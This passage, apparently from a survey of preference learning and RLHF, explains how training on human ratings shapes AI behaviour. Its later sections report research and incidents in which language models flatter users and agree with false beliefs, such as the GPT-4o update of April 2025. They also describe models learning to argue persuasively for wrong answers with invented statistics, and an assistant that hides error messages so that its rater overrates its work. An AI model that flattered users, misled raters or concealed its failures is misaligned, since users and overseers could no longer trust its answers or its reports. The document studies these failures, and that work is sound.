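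Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probabilities and that the person minimises expected harm. If the man overestimates risks, the inference can be badly wrong. Suppose he judges a 30 percent chance to be 45 percent, and a 40 percent chance to be 60 percent. His real threshold is then between 0.45 and 0.6, so he regards a missed illness as between 0.67 and 1.22 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. He may therefore consider the unnecessary treatment worse. As with Alice's poker hand, the observer needs to know what he believes in order to infer what he wants.

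The result suggests that preference labels on difficult comparisons are worth collecting. If one answer is both more accurate and clearer, a label reveals little about how a rater weighs accuracy against clarity. But the casino bet experiments showed that when two options are close, how the question is asked can change which one people prefer. So the comparisons that could reveal most about a rater's trade-offs may also be the easiest to influence.

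### Helping someone who is still finding out

The man with the treatment decision knew how much he minded each kind of mistake, but people can also be uncertain about what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models an assistant that tries to help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each round of the paper's version, the person asks for a machine, and the assistant plays either that one or another. The person then sees the payout, but the assistant sees only the person's requests.

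If she already knows which machine she likes best and only occasionally requests the wrong one, the assistant can play whichever machine she has requested most often. On average, it will make a limited number of mistakes however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning which machine she likes best.

Suppose a woman's usual café is worth 6 points to her every day. A new café is worth 9 points on five days out of six and 3 on the sixth, which averages 8. If her first visit falls on a bad day, and she always goes to the café with the best average so far, she will never go back. An assistant that books her most frequent request will keep booking the usual café, and she will get 2 points a day less on average than she would at the new one. Her requests will be perfectly consistent, like the choices of the players who stopped trying new fruits in the preference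 discovery game.

A better assistant would usually follow her most frequent request but sometimes send her to the other café, doing so less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that this eventually works if she most often asks for the option that has been best so far.

They also trained assistants for simulated people who played 50 rounds with four machines that each paid 1 or 0. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total payout, compared with no assistance, when it had the right model of how the person learned and when it wrongly assumed that she already knew what she liked.

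| How the person learns | Right model | Assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might prove very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

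Assistance that assumed the person already knew her preferences did worse than no assistance in four cases out of five. When Chan and colleagues used the same assumption to infer the payouts from a learner's first five choices, their estimate was sometimes worse than the one they had started with.

The person who switches after every loss gained the most from help. Her strategy is poor without help, because she leaves a good machine after one unlucky round. But the assistant can infer from each request whether she won the last round, so it can do the learning for her. With help, she scored 3.5 points less than she would have by always playing the best machine, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best unassisted learner. A person who chooses poorly can therefore still be easy to help if her choices are informative.

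These results come from simulated people with simple strategies. Each machine in the model also has a fixed average payout, so the person discovers tastes that already exist. The model doesn't cover someone who comes to like a café because the assistant keeps sending her there.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can infer without intervening. In one example, a user of a film service tries various genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her choices eventually become nearly as good as possible, the observer can learn her favourite genre but cannot count on learning how much she likes the others. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices give no evidence of whether she prefers comedies to documentaries.

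The observer can learn more if the person choosing follows the formula with β and her estimates of her own tastes become accurate over time. She will then keep choosing the other genres occasionally, in proportions that depend on their value to her. In the same way, the observer could infer that tea was worth about 1 more than coffee to the woman who ordered tea 67 percent of the time and coffee 24 percent. The observer can learn from such mistakes only if the formula correctly describes how people make them.

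### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Psychologists can help to improve models of human behaviour, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some error will always remain. If so, it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward. In 2022, two groups published mathematical analyses of this question. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferences become faulty.

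Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, and they considered such a person unlikely.

Under a further condition, though, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else, so better chocolate won't make someone who prefers chocolate choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. But in tests with simulated biases and with data from people playing the game Lunar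 Lander, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate were less optimistic in 2024, concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues measured the numerical distance between the true and inferred rewards, but two rewards can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

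Suppose the true values of two options are 0.01 and −0.01. With a β of 1, a person picks the first 50.5 percent of the time. If the values were swapped, she would pick it 49.5 percent of the time. An error of only one percentage point in the model is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking, which Skalse and Abate's measure counts as the largest possible error.

Their measure may seem harsh here, since choosing the worse of two almost equally good options does little harm. Small errors become more serious when a developer trains a system to maximise the inferred reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward that combines an answer's true quality with an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour. Training makes high-scoring answers more common by a factor of exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means the developer lets the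 system move further from its original behaviour.

Suppose that before training, a system gives a concise answer half the time and a padded one half the time. The concise answer has a true quality of 0.7 and the padded one 0.5. The reward gives 80 percent of its weight to quality and 20 percent to length, on which the padded answer scores 1 and the concise one 0. The concise answer therefore gets a reward of 0.56 and the padded one 0.60. With λ at 0.1, training leads the system to pad about 60 percent of its answers, and average quality falls from 0.60 to 0.58. With λ at 0.02, it pads about 88 percent, and quality falls to about 0.52. The error in the reward is the same in both cases, but quality falls further with the lower λ because the system is trained harder on that reward.

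Horter and colleagues try to reduce such errors by giving each label its own β. A language model estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher probability means a lower β. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts an even split whatever the rewards are, so the label has almost no effect on the fitted reward. If a rater avoids the mistake in the Linda puzzle, her label keeps a high β, because the estimate depends on her answer as well as the question.

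Horter and colleagues tested this on puzzles with known answers, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Systems trained with the adjusted β picked the unbiased answer more often than systems trained without it. But for some types of bias, the language model treated the unbiased answer as the biased one. The researchers corrected this with 20 annotated examples of each type, which they could get only because the puzzles had known answers.

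## Training that rewards agreement with the user, 2022 to 2026

Raters can favour agreement, and a system trained on their labels may learn to agree with people who are wrong. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Ethan Perez and colleagues made some of the first measurements of it in 2022, using multiple-choice questions. An invented user said he held a view, for example on politics or philosophy, and the researchers checked whether the model's answers leaned towards it.

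Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants on more ordinary requests. The assistants, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, have since been replaced. They gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said he liked it or had written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

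### What the labels favour

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether the feedback favoured this behaviour. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of preference labels that Anthropic had published, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted this formula to the labels:

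P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α_1 × φ_1 + … + α_23 × φ_23)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is how much its feature adds to the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward split into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the labels the researchers had held back, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did.

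Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. If an answer that matches the user's views beats an otherwise equal answer 56 percent of the time, the difference in reward is ln(56/44), or about 0.24.

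An answer can also match the user's views because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate these cases by having a language model judge whether the claims in users' messages were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. They studied three sets of labels. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's set chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment collects labels from people in five countries to capture diverse values. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer agreed more or less with the user than the rejected answer did.

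| Set of labels | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

The preference for agreement was small and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the labels don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's labels, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

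With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in both Anthropic's labels and Chatbot Arena. That preference is weak, but training hard on it can produce a strongly sycophantic system.

### How training amplifies a weak preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. In the ideal solution, RLHF makes each answer more or less likely than it was under the base model (the model before this stage of training), according to the answer's reward:

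new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / (average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's answers)

Here β measures how hard the developer trains on the reward. It equals 1/λ, where λ is the quantity from the earlier example of padded answers, and it differs from the earlier β, which described how reliably a person chooses.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the base model agrees with him in 40 percent of its answers. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 percent of the time, so the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If β is 1, each agreeing answer gets exp(0.4), or about 1.5, times the weight of a correcting answer. The odds of agreement rise from 40:60 to about 60:60, so the trained system agrees about half the time. If β is 5, each agreeing answer gets exp(2), or about 7.4, times the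 weight. The odds become 296:60, and the system agrees 83 percent of the time.

The table also shows what happens if raters have the opposite preference.

| β | Agreement if raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Agreement if raters prefer correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 8% |

The same training can therefore increase sycophancy or nearly remove it, depending on which answers have the higher reward. The result also depends on how often the base model agrees with the false belief. If it had done so in only 1 percent of its answers, training with a β of 5 would have raised this to about 7 percent.

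In this example every agreeing answer has the same reward. When rewards vary, agreement grows if the agreeing answers have the larger average weight, exp(β × reward), which can happen even if their average reward is lower. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.3, while 95 percent of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5 percent, which are very charming, have a reward of 2. The average reward for agreeing answers is then 0.1. Agreement falls slightly, from 40 to 39 percent, with a β of 1, but rises above 99 percent with a β of 5 because the charming answers then have very large weights. A developer who tested the reward only with light training could wrongly conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

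### The mixed-pair bias statistic

To find out when preference labels will produce such a reward, Shapira and colleagues study mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into a difference in reward, then average this difference over all the mixed pairs for a given request to get the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the statistic is positive, agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and light training makes the system more sycophantic. This result holds if the formula fits people's preferences exactly, or if the bias is large enough compared with the errors in the fit.

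The statistic can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most of these comparisons. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. Nine of the corrections are clumsy, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of them 55 to 45, so its reward is 0.20 higher. The tenth correction is so clear that raters prefer it 99 to 1, so the agreeing answer's reward is 4.60 lower. The average difference is (9 × 0.20 − 4.60)/10, or −0.28, so corrections receive a higher reward on average.

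The statistic measures a bias towards whatever the user believes, rather than towards one side of an argument. Raters could favour answers that agree with a user who thinks a tax is too high, and also answers that agree with a user who thinks it is too low. Including equal numbers of users from each side in the training data would not remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might be biased toward agreement. A rater may choose the answer that seems more supportive, even if he doesn't share the user's belief. Or he may share the belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to him. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be largest when people rate answers to their own questions. The large margin on Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since the voters there had asked the questions themselves, but the three sets of labels differ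 in many other ways.

### The penalty and the experimental test

In the knuckle-cracking example, a developer can cancel the effect by subtracting 0.4 from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief. Both kinds of answer then have the same reward, and agreement stays at 40 percent for every β. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty changes the trained system as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement with false beliefs. The penalty doesn't reduce the original 40 percent. The developer also has to recognise when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, and the system may learn to exploit mistakes in detecting agreement.

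Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and wrote requests in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each request, they told a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of requests.

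They next had a model write several answers to each request and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers, which has a similar effect to raising β, increased sycophancy on the requests where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This may help explain why some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell when Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model for Claude 2. Some kinds were present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

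The theory assumes unlimited preference labels and a training method that finds the ideal solution, but actual training has neither. The test of reward models used answers that a model wrote to specification, which may differ from those it would normally give. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether their penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

They think their results support replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or AI judges. That only helps if the rules don't reward agreement themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the model wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For 20 values chosen because they were likely to have this problem, a small model trained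 on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent after training on the opposite values. For 20 values chosen at random, training on the instructions increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

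In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

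A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.6 lower than correcting it, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 1 higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, agreement scores 0.28 lower overall. If each has half the weight, agreement scores 0.2 higher. With a β of 5, a model that started at 40 percent agreement would end at 14 percent in the first case and 64 percent in the second, even though each signal's scores are the same in both cases.

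Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

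OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when users like the model. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of, but someone could remain satisfied for years with a chatbot that never told her about her mistakes. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports the effect of removing each change separately, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

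The best recent comparison suggests that developers can largely prevent sycophancy but that many haven't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to invite it. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.2 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model. On average, inappropriate agreement was most common when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34 percent, compared with 14 percent when the user seemed open to it). Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. The messages came from invented users and were meant to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

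Reports on newer models are less systematic. PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending") reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users who are wrong. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from two American universities in which chatbots first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, but gave in after a user pushed back several times. One of the universities said AI companies had made substantial changes since that study. According to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, though the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

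### Whether people like it

The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it, which was not unusual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) reported two experiments with a total of 1,604 people on how sycophancy affects those who receive it. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

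They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 percent more often. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot either to endorse what people had done or to disapprove of it. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher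 in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, and telling them the reply came from an AI did not reduce the effects.

The higher ratings came from people whose judgement the chatbot had just influenced. Many of them called the chatbot that agreed with them "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised they were rewarding agreement. Training on their ratings would make the system more sycophantic.

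It is less clear how much harm the endorsement did. In the experiment with real conflicts, some people may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot also criticised people's behaviour, so guilt may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that some of the effect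 they found came from the criticism.

In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. They then chose which one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

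Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a trial in which 1,364 people used one of the three chatbots for three weeks or used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, which counts in its favour if we judge by experienced utility. But they also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general mood was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small, and social satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

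### Wanting support

Someone could reply that these choices are fine. People turn to friends for comfort as well as for corrections, and a person who wants comfort from a chatbot may know what she is getting. On this view, she is honestly reporting a reasonable preference when she rates a kind answer highly, and a developer who discounted her rating would be paternalistic.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) gives this reply some support. The researchers studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users resented ChatGPT's flattery. Some proposed bad business ideas to see whether it would object, and others checked several sources before believing it. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose and described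 it as helpful. The researchers conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. However, Reddit posts can't show whether the affirmation helped in the long run, and other users thought isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on it.

What people say they want from a chatbot also differs from what they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people about a problem on which they wanted advice. The participants cared much more about getting emotional support and recognition from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical information about equally from both. Yet in the choice experiment, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot did so largely because they felt understood. Perhaps they didn't know they would enjoy this until they tried it, as the discovered preference hypothesis suggests. Or perhaps a few minutes of enjoyable conversation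 made them care less about what they had originally wanted.

A chatbot can support someone without agreeing with them, for example by telling a man that his anger at his brother is understandable but that he should still apologise. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar distinction by writing endorsing and critical replies, each in a warm or a machine-like style. The warm style had no significant effect on people's ratings, while endorsement raised them in both styles. People therefore seem to have valued being told they were right, apart from any friendliness in the wording. But a friendly style is only part of what people mean by support, and a reply that acknowledged someone's feelings before disagreeing might have been rated more highly.

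A user who picks a warm reply that leaves out the flaws in her business plan may want encouragement but be willing to hear about the flaws too, or she may want to be told there are none. Her label is the same in both cases, and a reward model trained on many such labels will favour both the warmth and the missing criticism. To find out which she wanted, the developer would have to show her two equally warm replies, only one of which mentioned the flaws.

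## Raters who cannot check what they are judging, 2022 to 2026

A rater who wants only a correct answer can still reward a wrong one if she can't tell them apart. Like the man who heard a lie about boiler parts, she has a stable preference but may be wrong about how to satisfy it, and much of what she believes comes from the answer she is judging. So even on the stable-preference view, her label can be wrong.

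Collecting more labels for an answer helps catch an error only if each rater is more likely than not to notice it. Suppose three raters independently judge a wrong answer and the majority decides. If each has a 30 percent chance of approving it, the majority approves it about 22 percent of the time. If the answer is convincing enough that each has a 65 percent chance of approving it, the majority approves it about 72 percent of the time.

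### Answers that sound right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. They distinguished three kinds of reward. The first is correctness, which the developer wants. The second is human judgement, or whether a person with limited time thinks the output is correct. The third is a training proxy, an automatic score that imitates human judgement, used because asking a person about every output would cost too much. A system can raise its proxy score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

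In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as proxies for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. A pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the proxy rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of the problem's official tests. Each problem had 34 official tests on average.

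The raters were good at this kind of work. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All the raters earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

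The table shows how their judgements changed. A false approval is a wrong output that a rater accepted. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after (%) | False approvals, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
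| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Most raters, not just a few gullible ones, made more mistakes after training (71 to 90 percent, depending on the task and proxy).

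The raters' comments show how they went wrong. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong option and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written before training passed 58 percent of the official tests but was tidy enough for raters to spot the error. The program written after training passed only 27 percent of them, but it passed every test the rater thought of.

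As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions used for each task. The outputs became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less than with the proxies. Because training on the reading task rewarded only the choice of option, the arguments were often so unconvincing that raters said they were unsure. The models therefore seem to have learned to mislead because of flaws in the proxies rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

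### A second look at the experiment

These were small models that developers have long since replaced, and the way Wen and colleagues trained them has drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that, in more than 85 percent of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer and had to guess. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could score only how good an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same option about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

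They then gave the full passage to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from providing the full passage.

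Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of much rating, but their paper presented the method as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how much the experiment tells us about ordinary training. Their own evidence is also limited, because they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test whether this mattered.

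The two results are compatible because the judges used in training differed in whether they could check answers. People approved more wrong answers from Wen's models, even with the passage in front of them. Those models had learned from a judge that could not check anything, so they could score well only by being persuasive. When the judge could check, being correct was a better way to score well. Most real raters fall between these cases, with some time and some of the relevant facts. Neither experiment shows how much a current system would learn to mislead them. Developers can also rely less on raters for programs and other outputs that a computer can test thoroughly.

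### Failures that the rater never sees

A rater with unlimited time can still misjudge what an AI system did if part of it is hidden from her. AI systems now run commands, search the web and edit files, and the user may see only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a system learns from RLHF in this situation. In their model, the rater knows how much she values every possible course of events. She forms a belief about what happened from the part she can see, and rates the outcome by its average value under that belief. Her labels otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. With enough labels, RLHF trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

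In one example, an assistant installs a driver, which is worth 1 point to the user, and can then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure takes away 5. The assistant can also hide error messages. Suppose a hidden failure takes away 5 more points than a visible one, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing.

If the second program isn't in the log, the assistant may have stopped after the driver, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure. Her rating of such a log is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9), or −1.

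| What happened | What the log shows about the second program | True value | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| It failed, error visible | An error | −4 | −4 |
| It failed, error hidden | Nothing | −9 | −1 |
| The assistant didn't try | Nothing | 1 | −1 |

The hidden error earns a higher rating than the visible one, although it is worse for her. If the installation works 80 percent of the time, an assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 8 points on average and receives an average rating of 8. An assistant that hides errors is worth only 7 but receives an average rating of 8.6, so RLHF favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Training that rewards whatever looks good can produce it even if the assistant has no intention to deceive.

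A more suspicious user would prevent this. If she thought a silent log had a 60 percent chance of hiding a failure, she would rate it −5, and the assistant would do better to show its errors. In general, the assistant benefits from hiding errors if the probability she assigns to a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm she sees in a hidden failure. Here r is 5, so the threshold is 50 percent.

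But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 20 percent of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. The suspicious user would rate the resulting silence −5. If the assistant tries the installation anyway and leaves errors visible, the average result and her rating are both −1. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because leaving errors visible shows her that the assistant isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its performance. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

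They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best, a system trained with RLHF will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more of them would not prevent these failures.

A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behaviour, and taking the rater's beliefs into account fixed three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The fourth failed because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had turned error messages off, so no number of labels can show how the user values the two outcomes separately.

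Developers rarely know what raters believe, though, and the same problem made Alice's poker bet hard to interpret. The model also optimistically assumes that raters average over the possibilities correctly. Real users may not even consider that an error could occur without appearing in the log.

### What raters think the system can do

Even a rater who sees everything may have to guess what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two video clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other, a longer road well away from the edge. With the same goal of getting the passengers there quickly and safely, a rater should prefer the short road if the car drives perfectly but the long one if it sometimes swerves.

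To test whether people reason like this, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car. A second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving in these clips was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

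People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had watched the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The result is only suggestive. Dandekar and colleagues dropped more than 40 percent of the participants, mainly for failing attention checks, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general. But people who had seen it wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, so it probably did change their beliefs about the car.

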